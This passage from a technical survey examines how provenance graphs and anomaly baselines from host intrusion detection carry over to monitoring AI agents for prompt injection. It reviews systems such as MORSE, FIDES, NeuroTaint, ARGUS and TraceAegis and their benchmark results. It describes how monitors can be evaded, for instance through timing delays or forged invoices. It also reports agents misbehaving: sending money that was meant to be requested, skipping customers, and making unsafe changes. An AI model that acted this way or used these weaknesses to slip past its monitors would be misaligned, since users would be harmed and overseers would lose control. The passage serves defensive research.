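MORSE, built by Hossain and colleagues, works from ordinary audit logs and needs no changes to programs. It keeps the possible links but treats some as more important than others. It gives each file and process an integrity score for how far its data can be trusted, where 0 is the least trustworthy, and updates the score as data move. The score is easier to follow as suspicion, which is 1 minus integrity. Anything with suspicion above 0.5 counts as suspicious.

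When an ordinary program reads a file, it takes on the file's suspicion if that is higher than its own. When it writes a file, MORSE passes on the program's suspicion minus 0.2, unless the file's own score is already higher. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a malicious file whose influence passes through three ordinary programs:

| Step | Suspicion of the file | Still suspicious? |
|---|---|---|
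| File 1 arrives from an untrusted source | 1.0 | Yes |
| Program A reads file 1 and writes file 2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Program B reads file 2 and writes file 3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Program C reads file 3 and writes file 4 | 0.4 | No |

Hossain and colleagues reason that the attack could continue along this path only if file 1 took control of program A and made it produce a file that could take control of program B, and so on. They think it extremely unlikely that anyone could build such a series.

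Suspicion also fades with time, which the table leaves out. If malicious data are going to take over a program, they usually do so within a fraction of a second. MORSE therefore moves an ordinary program's suspicion towards a resting value of 0.25, halving the remaining distance every quarter of a second:

*s*(*t*) = 0.25 + (*s*₀ − 0.25) × (1/2)^(*t*/0.25)

Here *s*₀ is the starting score and *t* is the time in seconds. If a program starts at 0.85 and then reads nothing suspicious, its score falls to 0.55 after a quarter of a second and to 0.40 after half a second.

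MORSE applies none of this fading to a program it already classifies as suspect. On the office computer, the browser saves the malicious download while still receiving it, so the file gets a score of about 0.8. When the user opens the file, the new process runs suspicious code, so MORSE treats everything the process writes as suspicious, no matter how long the process waits or how many copies it makes.

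Hossain and colleagues tested MORSE on data from two DARPA exercises. Fading reduced the number of alarms by a factor of 11.4 on average and the size of the attack graphs by a factor of 35, but the effect varied widely between attacks. The graph of one attack through a browser extension fell from about 13,100 nodes to 24, while that of another browser attack had 11 nodes with or without fading. The largest graph, which involved a compromised remote-login server, shrank from 59,967 nodes to 1,988. The server stayed in use for the rest of the recording, and anything it did in that time might have been malicious. Storage was not a problem, since MORSE can discard most events without changing what depends on what, and its dependency graphs for the exercises' 809 million events took only 0.9 gigabytes of memory.

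Hossain and colleagues report that MORSE missed no attacks at the chosen settings. When they raised the reduction in suspicion at each write above 0.25, it began to miss some. Downloaded data that passed through a channel between two programs and then into a file could lose enough suspicion to count as safe. An attacker might also try to exploit the fading by adding delays or intermediate copies. The researchers argue that this is difficult, because the attacker would have to use programs that MORSE has not yet marked as suspicious, but they do not rule it out.

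Fading leaves the underlying graph intact, so an analyst who suspects something is missing can change the settings and search again in a fraction of a second. By contrast, an investigator using BEEP cannot recover a handover that the altered program never reported.

### Learning where suspicion should spread

MORSE applies the same fading rates to every ordinary program. In *Incorporating Gradients to Rules*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that one setting cannot suit all events. For example, a remote-login server often starts a command shell, but a browser rarely does. Their system, CAPTAIN, learns separate settings from a period of activity that its operators believe was free of attacks. It adjusts the starting score of each file or network address, the rate at which each kind of event spreads suspicion, and the score at which each kind of event raises an alarm.

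The spreading rate, *g*, lies between 0 and 1:

new score = *g* × (score under the general rule) + (1 − *g*) × (old score)

Suspicion spreads in full at *g* = 1 and not at all at *g* = 0. CAPTAIN begins with the most cautious settings, with every rate *g* at 1 and a starting score that marks every outside address as untrusted. During training, it treats each alarm as false and adjusts the settings that contributed to it. A penalty for moving away from the initial settings keeps it from becoming too lenient.

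In one dataset, CAPTAIN learned a rate of 0.63 for Firefox reading a system library and 0.99 for Firefox loading the same library as code. If the library were fully suspicious and Firefox had a suspicion score of 0, reading the library would raise Firefox's score to 0.63 and loading it would raise the score to 0.99. The difference makes sense because loaded code can directly control the program.

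Across seven datasets, CAPTAIN raised 11.49 times fewer false alarms on average than the researchers' reimplementation of MORSE. The improvement ranged from 1.58 to 276 times, and CAPTAIN still raised about 101,000 false alarms on one dataset. It used 5.6% more processor time than MORSE during detection. In a separate comparison on three datasets from one DARPA exercise, the two systems found the same number of individual malicious files, processes and connections.

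These figures count alarms rather than links, so they cannot be compared with BEEP's 13.5-fold reduction. They also reflect more than dependency explosion. When Wang, Shen and colleagues tested the three kinds of setting separately, the starting scores accounted for most of the improvement. CAPTAIN's advantage therefore comes more from how much trust it assigns each source at the start than from limiting how suspicion spreads.

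CAPTAIN also needs a clean training period. In one exercise, a mail server that later delivered a malicious attachment had already caused alarms during training. Without the penalty, CAPTAIN rated the server as almost fully trusted after training and missed the attack. With the penalty, the server's suspicion score ended at 0.512, just high enough for CAPTAIN to detect the attachment.

### False links and missing links

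Every remedy so far removes or discounts possible links, and so risks losing real ones. If the log is complete, the cautious assumption misses no real influence, but it creates a great many false links between unrelated events.

Graph size is a poor measure of how well a method balances the two, because it includes both real and false edges. Lee and colleagues showed this with the malicious download in the first row of their table. The user had followed a link in a phishing email, and the ordinary audit log produced a graph of 354 edges. An older method, which cut the execution wherever a program read from the network, reduced the graph to 145 edges. But it also removed the path to the phishing email, so an investigator could not have used the graph to find the source of the download.

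Timing was no better at identifying the source of the malicious file. The connection closest in time to the file being written was to Google, and 21 harmless connections had been active between the visit to the malicious page and Firefox saving the file. *SoK*, the survey of how host detectors handle time, likewise calls timestamps a "weak proxy for causality", because programs often defer work.

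A false link adds everything behind it to the search, as the shell's history file did, and may lead an analyst to blame the wrong program or person, but the true source is still in the result. A missing link can hide the source altogether, and the risk grows with the length of the path. If, again for illustration, a method keeps 98% of real links and its losses are independent of one another, an attack path of ten links would survive intact only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

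How many false or missing links are acceptable depends on how the graph is used. An investigator who already knows that something was stolen can start with a narrow search and widen it if it finds too little. A system that blocks actions automatically can't go back and correct its search, so it will stop legitimate work if the graph has false links and let attacks through if links are missing. Anyone who builds a provenance graph for an AI agent has to choose between the same errors, because before each tool call the model receives the text of the run so far, any of which could have influenced the call.

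## What it means for an agent's action to depend on what it read

Before each tool call, the language model receives the text of the run so far, called its context. An ordinary log does not show which parts of the context affected the call, so a recorder that must not miss any influence has to link the call to all of them. This casts doubt on the second premise of the argument for borrowing, that a graph's edges track real influence. Several research groups have tried to identify the links that matter, but they do not all define dependence the same way.

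### 4,950 links from 100 steps

Each step in a run can depend on every earlier step, so a run of *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links. If each step actually uses two earlier ones, a run of 100 steps has 4,950 possible links but only about 200 real ones. A run of 200 steps has 19,900 possible links and about 400 real ones, so the share of false links grows with the length of the run. The cautious graph includes every possible link, so tracing backward from the last step of the 100-step run returns all 99 earlier steps and gives an investigator no more information than the log.

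A language model processes its whole context together, so a monitor cannot separate the sources in it by tracking loop iterations, as it can with a browser or mail server.

The same problem appears in information-flow control, a family of methods that label data and use the labels to restrict where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies these methods to agents. The simplest labels mark data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret, and anything made from several inputs inherits all their restrictions. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Nobody can yet track labels precisely through a language model, so the model's reply inherits the restrictions on everything in its context.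 After the agent reads one untrusted web page, everything it produces counts as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and lists it among the field's open problems.

Recording at the operating-system level does not avoid this problem. The monitor in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) marks any process that opens a sensitive file. If a tool reads such a file and returns the text, the mark passes to the agent program and to every command the agent starts for the rest of the session. If a coding agent reads a password file at step 3, the test run it starts at step 90 also counts as a possible carrier of the passwords.

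False links of this kind cause practical problems when a system acts on them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that strict label-based defences have reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents complete by up to 30%. It gives the example of a harmless email that contains a to-do list of ten items. Once the agent has read the email, its context is untrusted, and a person has to approve each of the ten actions separately.

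### Three meanings of dependence

Suppose an agent organises team lunches. On three occasions, something it read affects what it does:

| Meaning of dependence | What the agent reads | What it does | Evidence of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content carried over | A restaurant's email offering a terrace table from half past twelve | Sends an invitation to eat outdoors at 12:30 | The invitation repeats the email's meaning, though few of its words |
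| Influence on a choice | A forecast of rain | Books an indoor room, giving only a date, a name and the number of guests | With a forecast of sunshine, it would have booked the terrace |
| Reuse through memory | In January, a message about a colleague's nut allergy, which it saves as a note | In March, in a new session, orders a menu without nuts | A record that connects the note to the January message |

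A search for copied text would probably miss the link in all three cases. A search for similar meaning should find the link between the email and the invitation, but it could miss the one to the indoor booking, which doesn't mention the weather. Reuse through memory describes the route that influence takes, so it can occur together with either of the other two. The March order might repeat the note's words, or the note might only lead the agent to choose a different caterer. Either way, a recorder that discards its graph at the end of each session loses the link between the note and the order.

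Taint tracking in ordinary programs also has trouble when data influences a choice, as with the program that answers "yes" or "no" to a password. In *SPA* (2026), the agent first writes its plan as a small program, and a checker gives every step inside a conditional branch the label of the data that decided the branch. If the plan is to book the indoor room in case of rain, the booking gets the forecast's label. This works because the condition is written in the plan. When a model reads the forecast and books a room without writing a plan first, a checker has no branch to inspect.

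FIDES guarantees only that data will not flow directly to a forbidden place. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who watches which tools the agent calls could still infer a limited amount about what it read. They consider a guarantee that also covered the agent's choices too restrictive, because it would in effect forbid the agent from calling any tool with publicly visible results after it had read something secret. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of information flow in agents, points out that a guarantee that does not cover choices is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. This is normal for a language model, which may treat any text it reads as an instruction.

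A counterfactual test seems to cover all three meanings. It checks whether the action changes when the source is removed and everything else stays the same. Without the restaurant's email, the invitation could not give the right time, and without the January message, the March menu might include nuts. But the test can give misleading results. If the agent had read two forecasts and both predicted rain, removing either one would change nothing, even though the agent based the booking on them. A model's output also varies from run to run, so a different booking on a second attempt might have nothing to do with the missing forecast.

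A user would want all three actions in the table, so finding that an action depended on outside text is not enough to justify an alarm.

### How NeuroTaint looks for influence

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which looks for all three kinds of dependence in the log of a finished run. An operator first lists the sources, which are tools that can return text written by outsiders, such as web search or email. The operator also lists the sinks, which are tools whose use could do harm, such as sending email or running code. NeuroTaint then works as follows:

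1. It builds a provenance graph with a node for each tool call. The edges carry a label for the source, the type of evidence for the link, and a confidence score.
2. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the source labels with it. It also stores the whole graph at the end of a session and reloads it at the start of the next, so a note retrieved in March still carries its label from January.
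3. When the agent calls a sink, NeuroTaint collects every piece of source text that could have reached the call.
4. It searches the call for content from those sources, starting with the cheapest method. It looks first for a unique marker that it added to the source when the agent read it, and then for shared wording. Next it converts the source and the call into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares them. Finally, it repeats this comparison with short passages of the source, because one relevant paragraph may have little effect on the score of a long web page.
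5. If it finds no shared content, it tests for influence on the choice. It replaces the source with a neutral text, such as a statement that the search found nothing relevant, and gives both versions of the history to a second language model. This judge says whether the agent would still have made the call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the action.

In the lunch example, the comparison of meanings should connect the email to the invitation. The indoor booking shares no content with the forecast, so it should go on to the judge. When there are several sources, NeuroTaint replaces them one at a time, which would not resolve the case of the two forecasts.

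Under its published instructions, the judge predicts what the agent would have done with the altered text, without rerunning the agent. The judge also estimates its own confidence in that prediction, and Cai, Wen and colleagues say this score is not a calibrated probability.

The order of the tests also matters, because NeuroTaint consults the judge only when it finds no shared content. If a call resembles a source closely enough, NeuroTaint reports a link without checking whether the source made any difference. An agent that had decided on the terrace before opening the restaurant's email might still send an invitation that closely resembles the email.

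### What TaintBench measures

Cai, Wen and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built on 20 open-source agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, text from a source is supposed to reach or influence a sink. In the other half, the source and the sink may both appear, but the source is not supposed to affect the action. They compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES that treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of influence. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real links and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.928. The FIDES version found 108 links and raised 106 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.522.

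| Type of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source affects the action** | | | |
| Copied or nearly copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Relevant text scattered through a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on a choice | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Reuse in another session or by another agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Other | 13 | 12 | 4 |
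| **Source does not affect the action** | | | |
| Action on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Action the model could produce from general knowledge | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Other | 180 | 1 | 94 |

FIDES missed 25 of the 30 cases of reuse because it had no record of the earlier session. NeuroTaint did far better on these cases and on those where a source influenced the agent's choices. But it wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the action only shared a topic with the source, as expected of a method that counts similar meaning as proof. Agents often write about what they have just read, so this error could be much more common in real use than it was in these 400 scenarios.

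The low score for FIDES should be interpreted with some caution. A detector that flagged every scenario in this evenly divided benchmark would score 0.667, well above FIDES. The FIDES baseline flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks. FIDES was also designed to decide whether an action may go ahead, whereas TaintBench measures how well a system identifies the source of an action. On InjecAgent, a public benchmark that labels actions as safe or unsafe, the two systems scored almost the same, at 0.994 and 0.993 in the basic setting. Both scored 0.760 on a selection of cases from ToolEmu, a similar benchmark.

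There are also reasons to doubt that NeuroTaint would do as well elsewhere. The same researchers designed the detector, wrote the scenarios and decided on the correct answers, although they fixed the answers before comparing the systems. They also report using a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60, for what they call safe-control policies. If these policies covered the scenarios without real influence, as the name suggests, the stricter threshold would have reduced false alarms. Someone monitoring a working agent could not choose the threshold this way, because they would not know in advance which runs are safe.

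The correct answers describe what each scenario was designed to do, which may differ from what happened in a particular run. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that usually followed the planted text. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's F1 score fell to 0.678, and it flagged only 54.7% of the scenarios meant to contain a link. The stronger model probably ignored much of the planted text, in which case there was often no influence to find. The published score doesn't distinguish those cases from links that NeuroTaint missed.

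NeuroTaint audits a run after it has finished, so it can explain a harmful action but cannot prevent one. The audit takes an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution. It also requires a log of the model's written reasoning, which may leave out what led to the action.

### Permission, influence and support

When a person asks an agent to "pay my latest electricity bill", the agent has to find the amount and the account number, so the payment must depend on a document that somebody else wrote. NeuroTaint should correctly report a link from the bill to the payment and leave the user to decide whether the link is harmful.

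FIDES decides whether the agent may make the payment. It can limit the spread of labels by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can then forward three emails to a colleague without reading them, so their content cannot affect its decision to send them. The agent can pass the bill's contents to a payment tool in the same way, but they remain untrusted, so a strict policy would still require the user's approval.

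Some tasks require the agent to choose based on untrusted text. For these, FIDES can send a question to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only in a fixed format. If the question is whether the forecast predicts rain, and the model can answer only yes or no, the forecast can contribute at most one bit of information to the booking. An operator may consider that safe enough.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a simple agent under the same enforcement. Kolluri and colleagues later built a version called Prudentia, in which the agent is told the labels and rules and can plan around them. The agent can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document, so the email with ten to-do items needs one approval instead of ten. Prudentia reduced human approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

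Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, check instead whether trustworthy evidence supports the action. Their system, also called ARGUS, builds a graph with an edge from every item in the model's context to the action that follows, so the graph contains all the links of the cautious assumption. ARGUS then uses language models to judge which parts of the context can justify the action:

1. It derives limits on the task from the user's request.
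2. It divides each new document into passages and labels them benign or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that nothing earlier in the run supports.
3. Before any action that changes something, it traces each detail of the action back to the passages it came from.
4. If any detail rests on an anomalous passage, it checks whether the benign passages would be enough to support the action by themselves.
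5. It also checks that the action stays within the limits of the user's request, and blocks the action if either check fails.

The amount and account on a genuine bill should pass these checks. If an outsider added a request for an extra payment, ARGUS should label that passage anomalous, and the rest of the bill would not support the payment.

Weng and colleagues built a benchmark of 320 attacks for tasks like this, in which the agent has to rely on what it reads. ARGUS reduced the share of successful attacks from 28.8% to 3.8%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 87.5% of its tasks with ARGUS and 92.5% without it. When people with full knowledge of the system rewrote the attacks, 5.9% succeeded. ARGUS was weakest on messages passed between agents, where the success rate rose from 2.5% to 15%.

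The graph helps ARGUS find relevant evidence, but most of the benefit came from a language model's judgement of whether a passage belongs in its context. When the researchers treated every document as benign, 25% of attacks succeeded. When they left out the tracing of individual details but kept the other checks, 7.5% did.

Evidence that supports an action can also be false. In one test, a forged invoice was the only source for the recipient's account number. ARGUS allowed the payment because it was consistent with the invoice. Weng and colleagues suggest that signed records and checks on the sender could help, since nothing in the agent's own run would have exposed the forgery.

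Checking for support is also useful when no outsider is involved. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) give an example in which a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent sends him $30 instead. The user's request clearly influenced the transfer and supplied both the name and the amount, but it does not justify sending money. Similarly, a web page prompted the false murder tip, but nothing in the run supported it.

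ProvenanceGuard checks whether the tool suits the request, whether the details come from the context, and whether the request could reasonably mean something else. On one benchmark, its average error rate on unjustified actions was 1.8%, compared with 42.9% for a language model asked to judge the action directly. On another, the rates were 17.3% and 32.1%. The researchers studied misunderstandings and unjustified assumptions, so these figures do not measure how well the method would detect an agent that deliberately broke its instructions.

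### Testing influence by changing the input

Unlike these systems, MELON, one of the defences that Weng and colleagues compared with ARGUS, tests for influence by running the agent again with the user's request masked. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, something it read may be directing it. MELON allowed the fewest attacks on their benchmark, 1.6%, but the agent completed only 65% of its tasks when there was no attack, probably because these tasks depend on outside documents. A genuine bill might lead an agent to make a payment even without the user's request, so the test cannot reliably distinguish legitimate influence from an attack.

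Costa and colleagues describe a different approach, developed by Siddiqui and colleagues, that estimates which messages influenced a reply and then generates a new reply from those messages alone. If the estimate leaves out an important message, the new reply may be worse, but it cannot depend on that message. The method avoids the usual risk of deleting a real link from the record because it also removes the message from the agent's input.

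*GIF* (2026) treats influence as a matter of degree. It slightly changes the numerical representation of each passage and measures the passage's influence by how much the probabilities of the model's possible outputs change. This suits language models better than a yes-or-no label, since almost any text in the context might affect the output slightly. But someone still has to choose how much influence is enough to add an edge to the graph. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that use an outside provider's model usually lack.

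More detailed records can remove some links without measuring influence. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) tracks the sources of each argument in a tool call separately, so an untrusted message need not make the recipient's address untrusted. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also records sources for each argument. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) labels data by the website it came from and records which earlier items the agent used to produce each new one. These records help only if the recorded sources are correct. When a model writes an argument after reading ten documents, the monitor again has to guess which of them it used, rely on the model's own report, or list all ten.

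### Dividing a run into units

Execution partitioning reduced dependency explosion on ordinary computers by linking outputs only to inputs from the same unit of work. The most obvious unit for an agent is a user's prompt and the steps that follow it. If a 100-step run consists of ten prompts with ten steps each, linking steps only within a unit reduces the possible links from 4,950 to 450.

But a new prompt does not usually clear the model's context. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare two restaurants and then writes, "Book the cheaper one." The booking depends on prices the agent read under the first prompt. If the second prompt starts a new unit with no link to the first, a backward search from the booking finds the user's instruction but not the prices. The search would also miss a malicious page that the agent read under one prompt and acted on under the next.

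A link between the two units would preserve the path. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of the same name that keeps such a link when it starts a new label for each independent prompt. An investigator who follows the link still has to search everything in the earlier unit, including material unrelated to the booking. Bao and colleagues have not measured how many false links remain or how many real ones their method misses.

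BEEP's units worked because programs handled most requests separately. The closest equivalent for AI agents is to split jobs among agents with separate contexts. If one agent reads the restaurant reviews and another handles payments, the payment agent can depend on a review only through a message or a shared file. A recorder can then leave out any other link between the reviews and the payments without guessing.

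In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this arrangement without running any language models. They divided tasks of up to 20 tool calls among groups of agents, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many calls ended up labeled sensitive. An agent that received sensitive data kept the label for the rest of the task.

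Using more agents reduced the spread of the label, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. Direct connections also helped, because a message sent through an intermediate agent passes its label to that agent too. In one test with five agents and four sensitive calls, sending all messages through a central coordinator increased the share of labelled calls by about five percentage points compared with direct communication. But connecting every pair directly takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20, and someone has to monitor each link.

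The problem remained in every arrangement. Even when agents communicated directly and only as the task required, once an agent had handled sensitive data, its later calls also carried the label, whether or not they used the data.

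## Whether an agent has a normal behaviour to depart from

An anomaly detector's baseline, its model of normal behaviour, is useful only if that behaviour stays much the same. This is the third premise of the argument for borrowing from host intrusion detection, and it often fails on company computers. Results for AI agents look better, but most come from agents built for one kind of job, and the results worsen when users make requests in a different style.

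### Unusual or harmful

Unusual activity can be harmless. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who downloaded a large number of images during an online meeting. The computer's earlier records contained nothing similar, so the download caused false alarms.

Harmful activity can also look normal. Suppose a company asks an agent to warn every customer who bought a faulty heater, and the agent leaves out a third of them. It still looks up customers and sends emails, as it would in a correct run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, because it looks like ordinary text and tool use.

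*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, defines anomaly detection for agents as detecting departures from "normal or expected" behaviour. The two can differ, because normal behaviour is what the agent did in earlier runs and expected behaviour is what the present task requires. A baseline of past runs can only help detect departures from normal behaviour, so it can't help with the incomplete warning to customers, which is normal but not expected.

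A detector also needs a threshold for how large a departure must be to raise an alarm. *Skynet* (2026), which describes a detector for whole agent runs, sets the threshold from a false-positive budget, the share of harmless runs that the operator is willing to flag. With a budget of 1% and 1,000 harmless runs to learn from, the threshold is set so that only ten of those runs score above it. If the agent's work then changes, far more than 1% of its harmless runs may score above the threshold.

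### Baselines from other computers

Xiao and colleagues tested how well baselines work outside the DARPA datasets. They collected records from two security services at a large technology company, one with about 5,000 Windows users and the other with about 10,000 Linux users. They used these records and two test machines of their own to build datasets for five detectors that learn from benign activity: Magic, Flash, Orthrus, Kairos and Nodlink. They ran the detectors with their published settings.

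Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious item a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC does not depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold.

| Source of the baseline | Computer monitored | Average AUC of the five detectors |
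|---|---|---|
| Windows test machine | Windows test machine | 0.867 |
| A real user's Windows computer | Windows test machine | 0.599 |
| Linux test machine | Windows test machine | 0.486 |
| Linux test machine | Linux test machine | 0.506 |
| Windows test machine | Linux test machine | 0.642 |

On Windows, the average AUC fell by 26.77 percentage points when the baseline came from another Windows computer, and by 38.03 points when it came from Linux. On the Linux machine, however, the detectors did better with a baseline from Windows than with one from the machine itself. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the Linux records, which consisted mostly of programs starting and stopping and gave the detectors little to learn from.

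The fall between the two Windows computers has a different explanation. The real user's computer had made network connections and downloaded files, as the attacker did, so a baseline that included such activity made the attack look more normal. A baseline can therefore be too broad as well as too narrow, which is a concern for any agent that does many kinds of work.

### False alarms from harmless change

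Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of change over time on a Windows computer where new file names, commands and network addresses appeared every day. The detectors learned from its activity on 27 November and monitored it for the following week. Magic, Flash and Nodlink had false positive rates above 23%. Kairos stayed below 12% and Orthrus below 1%, but Orthrus's rate was low because its threshold made it flag very few nodes. On the Windows test machine, it had flagged only one of 44 malicious nodes.

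Learning what is normal over more than one day would probably have prevented some of these false alarms, and the computer was an extreme case. Even so, the researchers' data suggest that real activity varies more than the activity in the standard datasets. In one of the DARPA datasets, fewer than a fifth of the log entries were unfamiliar for over 96% of processes. On a real computer, this was true of only about 65% of processes, and about 20% had only unfamiliar entries.

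The researchers found three causes of the false alarms. Some activity appeared in the training record, but only rarely. For example, one Windows system process ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information, and the detectors flagged all of them. Rare activity accounted for about half of the false alarms from Magic and Flash. Other activity was entirely new, like the images downloaded during the meeting. In the remaining cases, the activity was the same but a detail such as a file name, a command's settings or a network address had changed. These changes caused most of Nodlink's false alarms, because Nodlink relies heavily on the text of commands.

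Their remedy works on the alerts after detection. It describes each process by the files, programs and addresses it used, giving more weight to those that few other processes used. It then groups similar processes and dismisses any group with more than 20 members as harmless. With Nodlink, this reduced the false positive rate from about 25% to about 10%. There were about a third as many groups as false alarms, so an analyst who checked one process per group would have about two-thirds less work.

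Xiao and colleagues tried the remedy only on Nodlink and do not report how many real attacks it would dismiss. Some attacks are repetitive too. In a cryptocurrency-mining attack they studied separately, Nodlink flagged about 27,000 malicious processes that corresponded to only 112 distinct entities. If many of those processes behaved alike, the remedy could have dismissed them.

A baseline can also contain an attack. In another real case, an intruder was stealing information from a computer before monitoring began, so the four days of training data included the theft. Four of the detectors had AUCs between 0.42 and 0.54, no better than guessing, but Nodlink reached 0.94 because the theft was a small part of the computer's activity. When the researchers trained Nodlink on clean data from their test machine instead, its AUC fell to 0.55, so using data from the same computer mattered more for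 Nodlink than using clean data. The researchers cannot release the study's data, which all came from one company, so others cannot check the results directly.

An agent that breaks its instructions from the start presents the same problem. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a dataset of 31,264 labelled agent runs, shows that an agent can complete its task while ignoring errors or making unsafe changes to outside systems. If such faults are common, a baseline of successful runs will include them as normal behaviour.

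### How far an agent repeats itself

Agents' behaviour also varies because a language model can respond differently to the same request. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models perform 19 short tasks ten times each. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same call, so every difference between runs came from the model.

Yagubyan compared the runs by their sequences of tools and by the arguments of each call. The first measure counts how many tool names would have to be added, removed or replaced to turn one run's sequence into another's, divides that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Two five-step runs that differ in one tool therefore score 0.8. The second measure is the share of arguments that two runs have in common, where arguments are the details the model fills in, such as a recipient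 or a date.

| Type of request | Similarity of tool sequences | Similarity of arguments |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Clear requests | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Agents therefore call tools in a fairly repeatable order, at least for clear requests. When a model's runs of a task followed nearly the same order, 90.2% of them were correct, compared with 61.2% when the order varied more. Variation in the arguments made no measurable difference to success, since much of it was only a reworded search or a date in another format.

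An unusual order of tool calls may indicate a problem, but often the problem is a failed attempt at the task rather than an attack. Arguments vary most between harmless runs, yet a hijacked payment may differ from a genuine one only in its account number. A baseline that only records which arguments are usual will therefore flag many harmless calls, but ignoring arguments altogether will miss the hijacked payment.

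The study used models that are now outdated, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4, and even its hard tasks took only three tool calls on average. Longer runs give an agent more opportunities to vary, so the figures may be lower for agents doing real work.

### TraceAegis and the order of a clinic visit

One way to deal with arguments is to check whether they make sense together. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this using only a record of tool calls and their results, without the agent's instructions or written reasoning.

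Their main example is an agent that helps patients prepare for a clinic visit. It has one tool that lists recognised symptoms, one that recommends departments for those symptoms, and 18 that each return a department's checklist. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs the checklists for orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch either one first. A baseline made of whole sequences would have to include both orders, or all 24 orders for a patient who needed four departments.

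TraceAegis instead breaks the runs into smaller parts:

1. It uses past runs to sort the tools into levels. The symptom list is on the first level, the recommendation on the second and the 18 checklists on the third.
2. It allows tools on the same level to run in any order, but each level must follow the one above it.
3. It splits every past run into units that pass through the levels once. The patient's run becomes one unit ending in orthopaedics and another ending in psychiatry.
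4. A language model summarises when each unit occurs. For example, the unit ending in orthopaedics might follow reports of knee pain or arm pain.
5. When a new run arrives, TraceAegis first checks its order. It flags the run if the agent fetches the orthopaedics checklist before it has looked up the symptoms.
6. If the order is acceptable, a language model compares the details with the summaries. A patient with foot pain should not be sent to the ear, nose and throat department, even though the agent used the tools in a normal order.

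Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on one that handles a car manufacturer's purchase requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 benign traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained a tool sequence that did not occur in normal work. The other half had a normal sequence but wrong details, such as a request for an audit service that went to the equipment division.

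With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis had an F1 score of 0.96 for the clinic and 0.93 for purchasing, according to the paper's results table (its introduction swaps the two scores). DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.85 and 0.84 when it judged the traces without the baseline. With four other models, TraceAegis scored between 0.74 and 0.95. The levels contributed more than the check of meaning. On the clinic traces, the score fell to 0.76 without the levels and to 0.91 without the summaries.

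The published precision and accuracy figures imply that the test included about 300 benign traces for each agent. TraceAegis would then have wrongly flagged about 10 of them for the clinic agent and 21 for the purchasing agent, or roughly 3% and 7%. In normal use, benign traces would far outnumber abnormal ones, so a much larger share of alerts would be false than in the test.

The researchers also tried TraceAegis on a company's own agent, which searches software for vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. It caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences created by the company's security testers. All three agents follow a set procedure, so TraceAegis had a normal order to find. The clinic agent, for example, cannot sensibly recommend a department before finding out which symptoms the recommendation tool accepts.

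Liu and colleagues designed TraceAegis's baseline so that new runs can add permitted relationships between tools but never remove old ones. If the clinic stops using a procedure, TraceAegis will continue to accept it. It will also continue to accept any harmful sequence that was in the runs it learned from.

### Agent-Sentry and the source of each argument

Agent-Sentry handles arguments by tracing each value to its source. An account number the agent has never used may be legitimate if the user typed it, but suspicious if it came from a stranger's email. The system therefore learns patterns in both the sources and the tools used.

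For every argument, Agent-Sentry records whether the value came from the user's request, from a trusted tool such as the user's contacts, or from an untrusted one such as incoming email. It also records whether the agent copied the value, derived it from something else or generated it. Before the agent does anything with an outside effect, such as sending money, the proposed call goes through up to three layers:

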